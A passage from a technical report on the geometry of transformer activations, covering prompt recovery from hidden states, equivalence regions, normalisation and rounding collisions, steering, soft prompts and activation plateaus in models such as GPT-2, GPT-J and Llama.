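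SIPIT recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took about 65 minutes. On Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. It tolerates errors in the activations as long as each is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates, but it needs the activations at all positions. The final vector alone identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that vector to future work.

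### What the distances say about behaviour

A distance far above $10^{-6}$ shows that two vectors are different, but the model may still predict the same next token from both. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of each. The next token was "dog" every time, yet the two closest final vectors in Llama-3.1-8B were 6.227 apart. That is ten times this model's smallest distance in the test tabulated above, where the closest pairs were almost identical pieces of Python code, most of which differed only in line breaks at the end.

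Distance is a poor guide to how much the output changes, partly because it ignores direction. In the toy model, one step changed the output more than 5,000 times as much as another step of the same length. At the last layer of a real model, doubling a vector of length 100 moves it by 100 but has almost no effect on the prediction.

In Llama-3 and Qwen models, the distances between prompts' vectors grow with depth. Von Strauss found that much of this growth occurs because the vectors get longer from layer to layer. After he divided by the average length, the separation between the closest prompts stayed roughly constant, so deeper layers don't necessarily distinguish prompts better.

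*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) separates the information that someone could recover from an activation from the directions that the model uses for prediction. It describes the latter with the Fisher information matrix:

$$F_x = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\nabla_h \ln p(y \mid h)\; \nabla_h \ln p(y \mid h)^{\top}\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation for prompt $x$, and the average is over next tokens $y$ drawn from the model's own distribution. A small step $\delta$ in the activation changes that distribution by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12 \delta^\top F_x \delta$. If this divergence is near zero, the step hardly affects the next-token distribution, but someone who inspects the activation can still detect it. An activation can therefore identify the prompt completely even if most differences between prompts have no effect on the next prediction.

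Some tokens also come close to colliding. *TIDE* (2026) compared the activations of pairs such as "their" and "there" in 250 sentence templates, using a Llama model with a billion parameters. The average distance stayed small in all but the last few layers, and for number tokens it was small even in the last layer. These near-collisions don't contradict the theorem because they aren't exact, but an equivalence region with a realistic tolerance could contain both tokens in such a pair.

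### What normalisation and the softmax collapse

The theorem doesn't apply to arbitrary vectors, and some different vectors give exactly the same result. The simplest case occurs when LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries, which turns both (1, 2, 6) and (11, 12, 16) into (−2, −1, 3).

In GPT-2, adding the same number to every coordinate of an activation doesn't change the model's output. Every attention block, every feed-forward block and the output step receive the stream through LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean. If 10 is added to every coordinate, the extra 10 stays in the stream, but LayerNorm removes it from each block's input, so each block adds the same update as before. The vectors $x + c\,(1, \ldots, 1)$, for all numbers $c$, therefore form an equivalence class at any insertion point, in any context and for any of the outputs in the previous section's table.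 Qwen2's RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so adding a constant does change its output.

Scaling (3, 4) to (6, 8) changes the result slightly because of the constant $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the two results differ by about three parts in a hundred million. This difference is far too small to matter at the last layer, where the model adds nothing more to the stream.

At an earlier layer, scaling has a larger effect, because the same update rotates a short vector more than a long one. Suppose the block adds the update (1, 0) to both (3, 4) and (6, 8). The results are (4, 4) and (7, 8), which point in different directions, and the next normalisation rescales them to (1, 1) and (0.93, 1.06). Later blocks then receive different inputs and produce different updates.

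The softmax collapses some vectors of logits, since adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. Whether it also collapses final vectors depends on the output matrix. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two normalised final vectors, and let $W$ be the output matrix with one row $w_t$ for each token. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their logits. It follows that

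$$\text{softmax}(Wh) = \text{softmax}(Wh') \iff (w_s - w_t) \cdot (h - h') = 0 \ \text{ for all tokens } s, t$$

The difference between the vectors must therefore be perpendicular to every difference between two rows. If two tokens have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vectors (2, 1) and (5, 4) satisfy this condition. Their logits are (2, 1) and (5, 4), and both give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Adding a third token with the row (1, 1) makes the probabilities differ, because its logit rises by 6 from the first vector to the second, from 3 to 9, while the other logits rise by 3.

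A large vocabulary makes such ties unlikely. In a space of $d$ dimensions, $d + 1$ rows in general position are enough to ensure that two vectors giving the same distribution are equal. Qwen2-0.5B has 151,936 rows and only 896 dimensions, so two different normalised vectors can't give the same distribution unless, after training, all the rows have the same component in some direction.

### Counting the dimensions of exact sameness

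Many vectors can nevertheless share an output, because a prompt has several input vectors but its next-token distribution depends on only one final vector. Take a model with RMSNorm and vectors of 768 coordinates, and let an experimenter choose all the input vectors of a ten-position prompt freely. This gives $10 \times 768 = 7{,}680$ adjustable numbers. To keep the next-token distribution exactly the same, the final vector has to stay the same, which imposes 768 equations. The number of dimensions left over is

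$$7{,}680 - 768 = 6{,}912$$

The first nine vectors can be changed slightly in any way, which gives 6,912 free choices and usually moves the final vector. If the Jacobian of the final vector with respect to the tenth vector is invertible, a small adjustment to the tenth vector can move the final vector back. The implicit function theorem then guarantees that the solutions near the original prompt form a smooth surface with 6,912 dimensions. If the Jacobian with respect to all ten vectors had a lower rank, the set of solutions could be even larger.

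Now suppose the experimenter can change only one vector. There are 768 numbers to choose and 768 equations to satisfy. If the Jacobian is invertible, no other nearby vector gives exactly the same distribution. There may be solutions further away, just as $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$ give the same logits in the toy model, but they are generally isolated points. A small tolerance turns each point into a region, which may be very long in directions that hardly affect the output. In particular, the output is almost constant along a curve on which only the length of the final vector changes.

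These counts are slightly different in GPT-2, whose vectors also have 768 coordinates, because LayerNorm removes any shift that adds the same number to every coordinate. Shifting the final vector this way doesn't change the distribution, so there are 767 equations instead of 768. With ten free input vectors, the inputs that give the same distribution form a set with 6,913 dimensions. With one free vector, they form lines instead of points.

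GPT-2 has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, each a single point in a space of 7,680 dimensions. The surface through one of these points contains infinitely many other combinations of vectors, but almost surely none of them is the input for another prompt, so the surface doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem.

### Requiring the same continuations

The surface has fewer dimensions if the model must also respond identically to whatever text comes next. Suppose that two sets of ten input vectors must give the same distribution both immediately and after the token "and". The second condition applies to the final vector at position 11 and adds another 768 equations. If the equations are independent, 6,144 dimensions remain. Matching ten distributions in total would then take 7,680 equations, one for each original dimension, and leave only isolated points. The vocabulary has tens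 of thousands of possible next tokens, and each adds its own equations. In GPT-2, however, the ten shifts, one for each input vector, still give identical results because they have no effect in any context.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a related result for steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations. Even if steering makes the activation at one position match another prompt's, the activations at the next position almost surely differ. One reason is that activations at later positions also depend on earlier parts of the text, where the two runs still differ.

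Inserting a vector near the end of the model can avoid this shrinkage. Qwen2-0.5B shares keys and values among its 14 attention heads, so in each layer a position passes on only 128 numbers as keys and 128 as values. If an experimenter replaces the vector entering the last layer at an earlier position, later positions receive only these 256 numbers from it. The vector has 896 coordinates, so it can vary in at least 640 dimensions without affecting the next token or any continuation. With three layers left, the position passes on 768 numbers, and at least 128 dimensions remain free. With four layers left, it passes on 1,024 numbers, more than the vector has coordinates, so this argument no longer guarantees any free dimensions.

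### Collisions from rounding

All these results assume exact real numbers, but computers round. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps about two to three significant digits, and the next number it can store after 256 is 258. If one update adds 0.3 to a coordinate of 256 and another adds 0.9, the result is 256 in both cases. Two activations become identical if rounding removes the difference between them in every coordinate.

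Some prompts must collide in this way too. Qwen2-0.5B has more possible 833-token prompts than its final vector has possible values at 16-bit precision, so at least two of these prompts must produce exactly the same vector. This argument doesn't show which prompts collide, and almost all sequences of that length are gibberish.

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) describes a more practical case, in which two prompts differ only in an extra copy of the last token. Their final vectors get closer as the prompts get longer, until the difference is too small for the number format to represent. The paper reports this convergence in Gemma 7B (2024) and notes that it happens at shorter lengths when precision is lower.

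For any given set of prompts, von Strauss derived how fine the rounding must be to rule out collisions. If a stored coordinate must be a multiple of $\Delta$, rounding moves it by at most $\Delta/2$ and moves the whole vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\Delta/2$. Two vectors at a distance of $m$ therefore stay distinct if

$$\Delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Llama-3.1-8B's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 64. Nikolaou and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.620 at the last layer, so rounding steps below about 0.0097 can't cause a collision between the embeddings they compared. At the first layer, the smallest distance is 0.001 and the limit falls to about 0.000016. Larger steps don't necessarily cause a collision, because these limits assume the worst case.

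Von Strauss tested the instruction-tuned version of this model on prompts cut from a pool of 100,000 texts. He found no collisions in bfloat16, and none after rounding the activations to 8 bits. With 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided, mostly in the deeper layers. His method spaces the levels evenly across a range set by the largest coordinate in the layer. If that coordinate is 30, the 4-bit step is 4, and every coordinate between −2 and 2 becomes zero. He rounded the activations after the run and did not feed them back into the model, so the rounding made the stored vectors identical without changing the model's predictions.

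## Vectors that belong to no token

A model's layers accept far more vectors than its embedding table holds. Experiments on equivalence regions use vectors from four sets, and a result for one set may not hold for another.

| Set | What puts a vector in it | How many there are |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | A token looks it up | At most one per row of the table |
| Prompt activations | Some prompt produces it at a given layer | Finitely many, if prompts have a maximum length |
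| Optimised vectors | A search finds it because it has a chosen effect | As many as the search has time to find |
| The whole space | It has the right number of coordinates | Infinitely many, in exact arithmetic |

The first two sets are the same at the input but diverge in the first layer. The trained model determines both, while the optimised vectors also depend on the experimenter, who chooses the effect, the starting point and when to stop.

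### How token vectors are spread out

Token vectors aren't spread evenly across all directions. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, measured the cosine similarity of every pair of token vectors in 13 models from around 2019. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For pairs of random directions in 768 dimensions, it averages 0 and is usually between −0.07 and 0.07. The token vectors of the smallest GPT-2 also have 768 dimensions, but their similarity averages 0.27. The average is positive in all 13 models, ranging from 0.02 in RoBERTa-base to 0.53 in DistilBERT.

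Token vector lengths also vary widely between models. The typical length is about 4 in GPT-2 and 522 in T5-small, so a step of length 1 is about a quarter of the typical length in GPT-2 but only about 0.2% of it in T5-small. A distance between vectors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical length for that model.

Positive similarities arise when all token vectors share a component. In *Mapping the semantic void*, Matthew Watkins (2023) measured this in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI released in 2021. GPT-J has 50,257 tokens, each with a vector of 4,096 coordinates. Most token vectors have a length close to 2, and their mean has a length of 1.718. On average, a token vector is 1.003 from the mean and 1.419 from another token vector.

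These four numbers fit together if each token vector is the mean plus a deviation of length 1.003, and the deviations are nearly perpendicular to the mean and to each other. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the typical length and the typical distance between tokens:

$$\sqrt{1.718^2 + 1.003^2} = 1.99 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{1.003^2 + 1.003^2} = 1.42$$

Watkins first described the token vectors as lying where two hollow shells intersect, one around the origin and one around the mean. Commenters objected that any Gaussian cloud in a high-dimensional space looks like this. One of them simulated 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The squared distance from a point to any fixed location is a sum of 1,000 terms whose random variations largely cancel out, so nearly all the points lie about $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times (3^2 + 1^2)} = 100$ from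 the origin and about $\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 32$ from the mean. Their distances from any other fixed location also fall within a narrow range.

Watkins accepted this, so the shells are not evidence of anything specific to language. The large mean does need explaining, because 50,257 random vectors of length 2, spread evenly around the origin, would have a mean only about 0.009 long. Something in GPT-J's training must have given its tokens a common component, which affects what the model does with vectors between them.

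### Which activations prompts can reach

After the first layer, prompts produce far more vectors than the table holds, but still only countably many, meaning that they can go in a numbered list. We can list all prompts by length, then alphabetically, and each prompt produces one activation at its last position. No list can contain all the real numbers, even for a single coordinate, so almost all of the space is missing from the list. Mishra and colleagues call the missing parts holes.

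They prove that steering almost surely moves an activation into a hole, both for a random steering vector and for the usual kind, which is the average activation on one group of prompts minus the average on another. The proof for the usual kind requires at least two prompts in each group. With one prompt in each, adding the steering vector to the second prompt's activation gives the first prompt's activation, which is not in a hole.

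Mishra and colleagues also looked for prompts that match steered activations in three models. They ran SIPIT, the algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, and found no match. A prompt built from the nearest tokens reproduced neither the steered activations nor the steered responses. Putting worked examples before the original prompt didn't reproduce them either.

The counting argument assumes exact arithmetic, which real models don't use. With 16-bit numbers, there are more possible long prompts than possible vectors, so counting alone can't show that any vectors are unreachable. But some still are. Normalisation limits the size of every update, so no prompt can produce an activation beyond a certain distance from the origin.

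The second weakness is more serious for the study of equivalence regions. A hole can be extremely close to an activation that a prompt produces, and even distant activations can lead to the same output. The theorem supports the claim in the paper's introduction that no prompt elicits the same internal behaviour as steering. But one caption states that no real prompt exhibits the steered model's behaviour, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a prompt if "behaviour" means the model's output text.

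### What "dimension" means for a set of separate points

Researchers often estimate the intrinsic dimension of a model's activations, meaning the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that for activations from prompts the true value is zero. One of the definitions they use is the pointwise dimension:

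$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\ln \mu(B(x,r))}{\ln r}$$

Here $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the data within a distance $r$ of the point $x$. On a flat sheet this share is proportional to $r^2$, so the dimension is 2. Around an isolated point, the share stops shrinking once the ball contains only that point. For one of 50,257 equally likely token vectors, the ratio $\log \mu(B(x,r)) / \log r$ is 0.78 at $r = 10^{-6}$ and 0.05 at $r = 10^{-100}$. It approaches zero as $r$ shrinks, so the dimension is 0. The layers can't raise the dimension, because they turn a finite set of inputs into a finite set of activations.

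Common estimators nevertheless give positive values. Schulte and Rügamer applied one to 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and the estimates rose in the early layers. The reason is that these estimators compare the distances from a point to its neighbours. In the simplest version, with distances $T_1$ and $T_2$ to the two nearest neighbours, the estimate at one point is

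$$\hat d = \frac{1}{\ln(T_2 / T_1)}$$

If the distances to the two neighbours are 1.0 and 1.1, the estimate is 10.5. If a layer adds 1 to both distances, they become 2.0 and 2.1, and the estimate rises to 20.5 even though the true dimension hasn't changed. Schulte and Rügamer found this pattern in the early layers of all three models, where the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. They suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the activations' variance is spread over different directions.

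When a paper reports that activations lie on a surface with, say, 20 dimensions, it is describing a smooth surface drawn through separate points. This can be a useful summary, but it doesn't show that vectors on the surface between the points act like activations from prompts, which only patching can test. An equivalence region, by contrast, contains a point and the vectors around it, so it can have as many dimensions as the whole space.

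### GPT-J's definitions of random vectors

Watkins tested the whole space by asking GPT-J to define vectors that belong to no token. He overwrote a row of the embedding table with a chosen vector and ran the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is", with the altered token between the quotation marks. GPT-J then continued the prompt with the most probable token at each step.

The idea came from an experiment on spelling. Watkins had found a direction for each first letter, and subtracting the direction for H from the token vector for "hatred" made GPT-J give the wrong first letter. The model's definition of the word hardly changed, and it was word for word the same for subtractions of 1, 2, 5 and 10 units. Subtracting 1 unit removes the vector's component along the H direction, and subtracting 2 reverses it. At 100 units, the definition was about a person who belongs to a group.

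This definition kept appearing for unrelated vectors, so Watkins sampled 100 random vectors at each of 112 distances from the mean token vector, from 0.018 to 22,026. For the mean itself, GPT-J generated the definition "a person who is not a member of a group". Most definitions were variations on group membership up to a distance of about 1, where the real tokens are. Definitions of animals appeared at about 1.2 and of plants at about 2.4. The definitions varied most between 5 and 10, where many described small, round or pointed objects. Beyond about 500, nearly all were about groups again.

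A random vector rarely acts like a real token, even at the same distance from the mean. When GPT-J defined 1,000 random vectors at distances between 0.9 and 1.1, 63% of the definitions were about membership. Most of the others were about being able to do something, making something or being in some state, and almost none named a specific thing such as a vegetable.

*Mapping the semantic void II*, the next post in the series, follows straight lines from the mean through ten real tokens. These are some of the results for "broccoli", whose own vector is about 1 from the mean:

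| Distance from the mean | GPT-J's definition |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.197 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.512 to 0.526 | a member of the British royal family |
| 0.542 to 0.581 | a vegetable of the cabbage family |
| 0.896 to 0.996 | "a vegetable with a green head and a stalk" |
| 5.9 to 94.2 | "a vegetable with a large head and a stalk" |
| 128.5 to 145.396 | a small green vegetable with a pungent smell |
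| 145.440 to 172.7 | a person in a group with common attitudes and beliefs |

If we count any definition of a vegetable as the same output, a single region covers distances from about 0.53 to 145.4. Requiring the wording to match splits this region into many pieces, one of which runs from 5.9 to 94.2. The outer border is sharp, since increasing the distance by 0.03% changes the output from defining a vegetable to defining a person.

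The same post also follows lines between pairs of the ten tokens, in ten equal steps. From "radio" to "laundry", the first four points gave exactly the same definition of a broadcast medium. After the midpoint, the definition became "a place where people go to buy or sell things", then a place for washing clothes, and then the act of washing. Most pairs switched from one token's meaning to the other's about halfway, sometimes with an unrelated definition at the border. Blends were rare, but between "Laos" and "trumpet", GPT-J described a trumpet-like instrument from the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia.

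A later round of the experiment covered fifteen other base models from the GPT-2, Pythia, OpenLLaMA, Mistral and StableLM series, none newer than early 2024. Group membership was again by far the most common theme. One definition, a person outside the Mormon church, appeared word for word in eight of the sixteen models, including GPT-J. The models differed more at large distances, where both GPT-2 models and the three largest Pythia models produced nonsense.

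### Normalisation and the wording of the prompt

Several commenters suspected that normalisation was behind the bands of definitions, and the geometry of the token vectors supports them. A random step from the mean is nearly perpendicular to it, so at a distance $r$ the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the mean is about

$$\frac{1.718}{\sqrt{1.718^2 + r^2}}$$

This is 0.96 at a distance of 0.5, 0.86 at 1 and 0.32 at 5. Since the blocks receive only a vector's direction, their input is almost the same for all vectors close to the mean. By a distance of 5 to 10, the random part dominates, which may be why the definitions vary most there. Much further out, the output along each line must converge, as it does for any vector that keeps getting longer. This doesn't explain why so many different lines end in the same definition.

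Two further observations fit this account. Vectors only 0.05 from the origin already have very varied definitions, as we would expect if a block enlarges a short vector to the same size as a long one. When the experimenter took random steps away from a real token, traces of the token's definition survived steps of length 4.6, but they disappeared after much shorter steps if the experimenter then moved the vector back to its original distance from the mean. After a step of length 3.85, moving back shrinks the token's own deviation from the mean to about 0.25, down from 1, but leaves the mean at 1.718, so the mean makes up a much larger part of what the blocks receive.

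The prompt's wording also affects the definitions. When Watkins opened the prompt with "According to the dictionary", about 90% of the definitions close to the mean became "'to be' or 'to become'". With "According to the Oxford English Dictionary", 95% became "'to be' or 'to have'". Farther from the mean, the themes stayed largely the same.

GPT-J writes about groups even when the prompt contains no altered token. When asked to define the empty string, it answered "A person who is a member of a group." Some Pythia models answered the same question with the definition about the Mormon church. Normalising an unusual vector can't be the cause, since these prompts contain only ordinary tokens. Always choosing the most probable token may contribute, because a series of likely words can form a strangely specific phrase.

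Most likely, the layers extract no usable information from these vectors, so the rest of the prompt determines the answer. If so, the vectors form a very large equivalence region, but only for prompts of this kind. The definitions are poor evidence that GPT-J's space contains a zone that represents people in groups.

### Soft prompts and misleading neighbours

A random vector usually has a generic effect, but optimisation can find vectors with a specific one. Prompt tuning, a method from 2021, places a few adjustable vectors $p$ in front of the token vectors of each input $x$. The model's parameters stay frozen, and gradient descent changes only $p$, so that the model $M$ gives the right answer $y$ as often as possible:

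$$p^* = \arg\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\text{loss}(M(p + x),\, y)\big]$$

The plus sign means placing one sequence in front of the other. The result is a soft prompt, and different random starting points lead to different soft prompts for the same task.

A natural way to interpret a soft prompt is to replace each of its vectors with the nearest token and read the text. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this text can be almost anything. They added a term to the loss that pulls the $L$ vectors of the soft prompt towards the token vectors $E[t]$ of a chosen text $t$:

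$$\text{loss}(p) + \gamma\, \frac{\|p - E[t]\|^2}{L}$$

They used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, and five tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The 62 chosen texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large collection. Each search began at the token vectors of the chosen text, with $\gamma = 0.01$. The researchers then found the nearest tokens, defined as those with the highest dot product, and measured how many words matched the chosen text.

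| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Word overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One soft prompt sorted news articles into topics with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens formed an instruction to combine two facts and draw a conclusion. Another rated film reviews about as well as an unrestricted soft prompt, although its nearest tokens were a line of C++ code. Pulling the vectors towards a correct description of the task reduced accuracy by an average of 1.6%, about the same as pulling them towards unrelated texts.

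Every token has a region of vectors that are closer to it than to any other token. Khashabi and colleagues argue that even narrow regions contain vectors with very different effects, because the model's layers can amplify a small difference at the input. In line with this, larger models lost less accuracy, with a drop of 0.2% for the largest GPT-2 and 1.2% for the smallest. The method worked badly with four-token prompts, where less than 60% of the words matched.

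The vectors nearest to a token therefore don't form an equivalence region. A soft prompt next to the C++ code makes the model perform a different task than the code itself does, while two soft prompts next to unrelated texts can make it perform the same task. The experiment shows only that distant inputs can have similar accuracy on a task. Their outputs can still differ, since two soft prompts with 92% accuracy can make mistakes on different reviews and give very different probabilities even where they agree.

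### A whole text in one vector

Kuratov and colleagues used a much stricter criterion, which was whether a model could reproduce the exact wording of a long text. They placed one adjustable vector in front of the text and trained it for up to 5,000 steps to make a frozen model predict each next token. They counted a text as stored if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly. One vector was enough to store 80 tokens in Pythia-160M, 512 in Llama-3.2-1B and 1,568 in Llama-3.1-8B.

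The texts didn't have to be in the model's training data. The maximum for Llama-3.1-8B was also 1,568 tokens for fan fiction from after October 2024, which is too recent for the model to have been trained on it. For random sequences of words, the maximum was 792 tokens, because the limit depends on how hard the text is to predict. The maximum grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens in Llama-3.2-1B.

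No token has an effect like this, so optimisation finds inputs that do things ordinary text of the same length can't. It also finds many different inputs with the same effect. In a separate test on Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a 2023 model, the researchers trained several vectors for each of a set of 64-token passages until the model predicted all 64 tokens correctly. The vectors for each passage therefore pass the same-greedy-continuation test with $n = 64$.

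Vectors for the same passage rarely had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they were often no more similar than vectors for different passages. The researchers also took 32 vectors for one passage and tested the straight lines between all 496 pairs. Every line contained points where the model made mistakes.

The solutions may be widely scattered simply because the searches began far apart. Each search started at a random vector, and random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the scatter doesn't necessarily mean that good solutions are rare or isolated. The test also requires only that the right token has the highest logit at each step. Unless there is a tie, a small enough change to the vector leaves all 64 predictions intact, so each solution is inside a small region that extends in every direction. The points in the previous section were isolated because the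 whole next-token distribution had to stay the same.

In the single-pass method of Mezentsev and Oseledets, the model can't use tokens it has already produced. Given one vector $e$ followed by copies of another vector $m$, Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced up to 724 tokens.

Two different vectors are essential. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B with copies of a single vector, it got only 45% of the tokens right in two-token texts and 17% in four-token texts. With identical vectors, the model predicts the same token at every position, so it can get at most one token right in a two-token text whose tokens differ. This happens for the same reason that "7" and "77" collide in Qwen2, since Llama models handle position in the same way.

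Straight lines between solutions failed in both studies. To find the curves that did work, Mezentsev and Oseledets trained a path between two solutions $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\, p_1 + 2t(1-t)\, q + t^2\, p_2$$

The point $q$ determines how the curve bends. Each optimization step picked a random $t$ between 0 and 1 and adjusted $q$ to improve the model's predictions at the corresponding point on the curve.

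Their solutions may lie closer together than those of Kuratov and colleagues because most of their experiments use the same $m$ for every text and starting point, so only $e$ can vary. Training curves between Kuratov and colleagues' solutions would be the most direct way to find out whether those are connected too.

### Models that receive non-token vectors by design

In all these experiments, the model had never received non-token vectors at its input during training. Some newer methods supply them on purpose. A reasoning model normally writes out its intermediate steps as text, one token at a time. The lookup turns only the chosen token into the next input vector, so the rest of the next-token distribution is lost.

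One alternative is to feed back a soft embedding, an average of token vectors weighted by their probabilities:

$$\tilde e = \sum_t p_t\, E[t]$$

If "quiet" has a probability of 0.6 and "dark" of 0.4, the next input is the point 40% of the way from the vector for "quiet" to the vector for "dark". *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) treats a chain of reasoning as a path through the space of token vectors and trains a mechanism that takes steps near this path. A few such steps reduce the number of tokens the model then writes. The approach requires vectors near token vectors to remain meaningful inputs, but the paper adds that this doesn't make arbitrary vectors useful.

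For GPT-J, an average over more than a few equally likely tokens might carry very little information. If the deviations of $k$ such tokens from the mean are perpendicular, the deviation of their average has a length of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two tokens, 0.5 for four and 0.1 for a hundred. GPT-J's definitions usually became generic at about 0.5. This extrapolates from one 2021 model, and a model trained on such averages could learn to use them.

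Even these methods don't necessarily reach a continuous range of vectors. If a fixed calculation determines the next input from the prompt, each prompt gives only one sequence of inputs, and the set of all such sequences is countable. The vectors don't match any row of the table, but most of the space still can't be reached.

In many models that accept images, a separate network divides the picture into patches and converts each patch into a vector with as many coordinates as a token vector. These vectors enter the language model alongside the token vectors for the text, and the model's layers are trained to use them on pairs of images and text. Schulte and Rügamer point out that their proof of zero dimension doesn't apply to image representations. If brightness is continuous, gradually brightening a photograph moves its vectors along a curve instead of from one isolated point to another.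 Digital files store brightness in small steps, so the number of possible images is also finite, but the steps are so fine that neighbouring images can have almost identical vectors. A vocabulary doesn't allow such small steps, since it has no token 1% of the way from "quiet" to "dark".

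## Stable regions and how far a vector can move inside one

To find how far an activation can move before the model's output changes, researchers move it a small distance, such as 1% of the way towards another activation, run the remaining layers, and repeat with larger steps. Around activations from real text, the output often changes little at first and then a great deal within a short distance. The neighbourhood in which it changes little is called a stable region, or activation plateau. Researchers look for its edge by rotating the activation in a random direction or by moving it towards the activation of another prompt.

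### Rotating an activation

Rotation changes an activation's direction but keeps its length, so any effect on the output comes from the direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, write the rotation of an activation $a$ by an angle $\theta$ towards a direction $v$ as

$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta \; a + \sin\theta \; \|a\| \, \frac{v_\perp}{\|v_\perp\|}$$

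Here $v_\perp$ is what remains of $v$ after subtracting its component along $a$. For example, let $a$ be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let $v$ be (1, 0). The component of $v$ along $a$ is (0.36, 0.48), which leaves (0.64, −0.48), or (0.8, −0.6) after scaling to length 1. A rotation of 40° then gives

$$0.766 \times (3, 4) + 0.643 \times 5 \times (0.8, -0.6) = (4.87, 1.14)$$

The result also has length 5. In a space of several hundred dimensions, a random direction is already nearly perpendicular to $a$, so the subtraction hardly changes it.

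In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel describe an experiment on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They ran the model on ten-token passages of web text and took the activation at the last position after the first layer. They then rotated each activation by increasing angles in a random direction and ran the other 11 layers on each rotated vector. The KL divergence from the original next-token distribution barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°.

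The same test was also run from random vectors, drawn from a normal distribution, to check whether the whole space is this insensitive, in which case the result wouldn't be specific to real activations. The random vectors didn't show the initial flat stretch. Heimersheim warns that this difference could have a trivial explanation, because GPT-2 may just behave strangely on vectors unlike those it normally works with.

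A rotation of 40° moves a vector by $2 \sin 20° = 0.68$ times its own length. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, give a typical length of about 56 for activations at the same point in the same model, so the shift is about 38. They also found that two activations from different passages were about 40 apart on average. A random rotation can therefore move an activation almost as far as the average distance between activations from different passages before the KL divergence rises much.

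The output changes sooner when an activation moves towards another passage's activation than when it moves towards a random point. Giglemiani and colleagues moved activations towards 1,000 activations from other passages in 100 equal steps and recorded where the final-layer vector changed fastest. The fastest change came 52% of the way along on average, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. It came 65% of the way along when the target was a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A stable region therefore has no single radius, and a figure such as 40° applies only to the kind of direction tested.

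The figure also depends on the output measure. Giglemiani and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between final-layer vectors and found that the plateaus weren't flat. The distance rose gently and almost linearly from the start, and the slope began to change noticeably about 30% of the way to another passage's activation. This initial rise tends to be hard to see in plots of KL divergence, because for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If the final vector moves at a steady rate, the first tenth of the movement produces only a hundredth of the divergence. Some of the flatness below 40° must come from this squaring.

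But squaring can't explain why real and random starting points differ, because the GPT-2 experiment used KL divergence for both. Giglemiani and colleagues also found a difference using straight-line distance. Real activations needed more steps than random ones to move the final vector by 20. They also built artificial activations using directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a few components. The plateaus around these were no flatter than those around random points, even when they matched several statistics of the components.

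Measuring a region's size from such curves requires choosing a tolerance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim define the plateau-breaking angle as the smallest rotation at which the output has moved by more than a threshold $T$. In this report's terms, the angle is how far the equivalence region with tolerance $T$ extends in one direction. They first tried a single threshold for all directions, but the most responsive directions had up to 70 times the effect of the least responsive ones, measured by KL divergence. Some directions therefore never reached the threshold, and others passed it almost immediately. They then set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the largest effect of the weaker direction. This allows comparisons within a pair, but angles from different pairs belong to regions with different tolerances.

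### Moving from one prompt's activation to another's

Janiak and colleagues used the second method, interpolation. Let $A$ and $B$ be the activations of two prompts after the first layer, at the last position. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 picks a point on the straight line between them. The experimenter patches this point into a run on the first prompt and measures how far the final-layer vector has moved:

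$$d(\alpha) = \| F_{p_A}(A) - F_{p_A}(A + \alpha(B - A)) \|$$

Here $F_{p_A}$ is the patching function from the first section. For 50 values of $\alpha$, the researchers plotted the relative output distance

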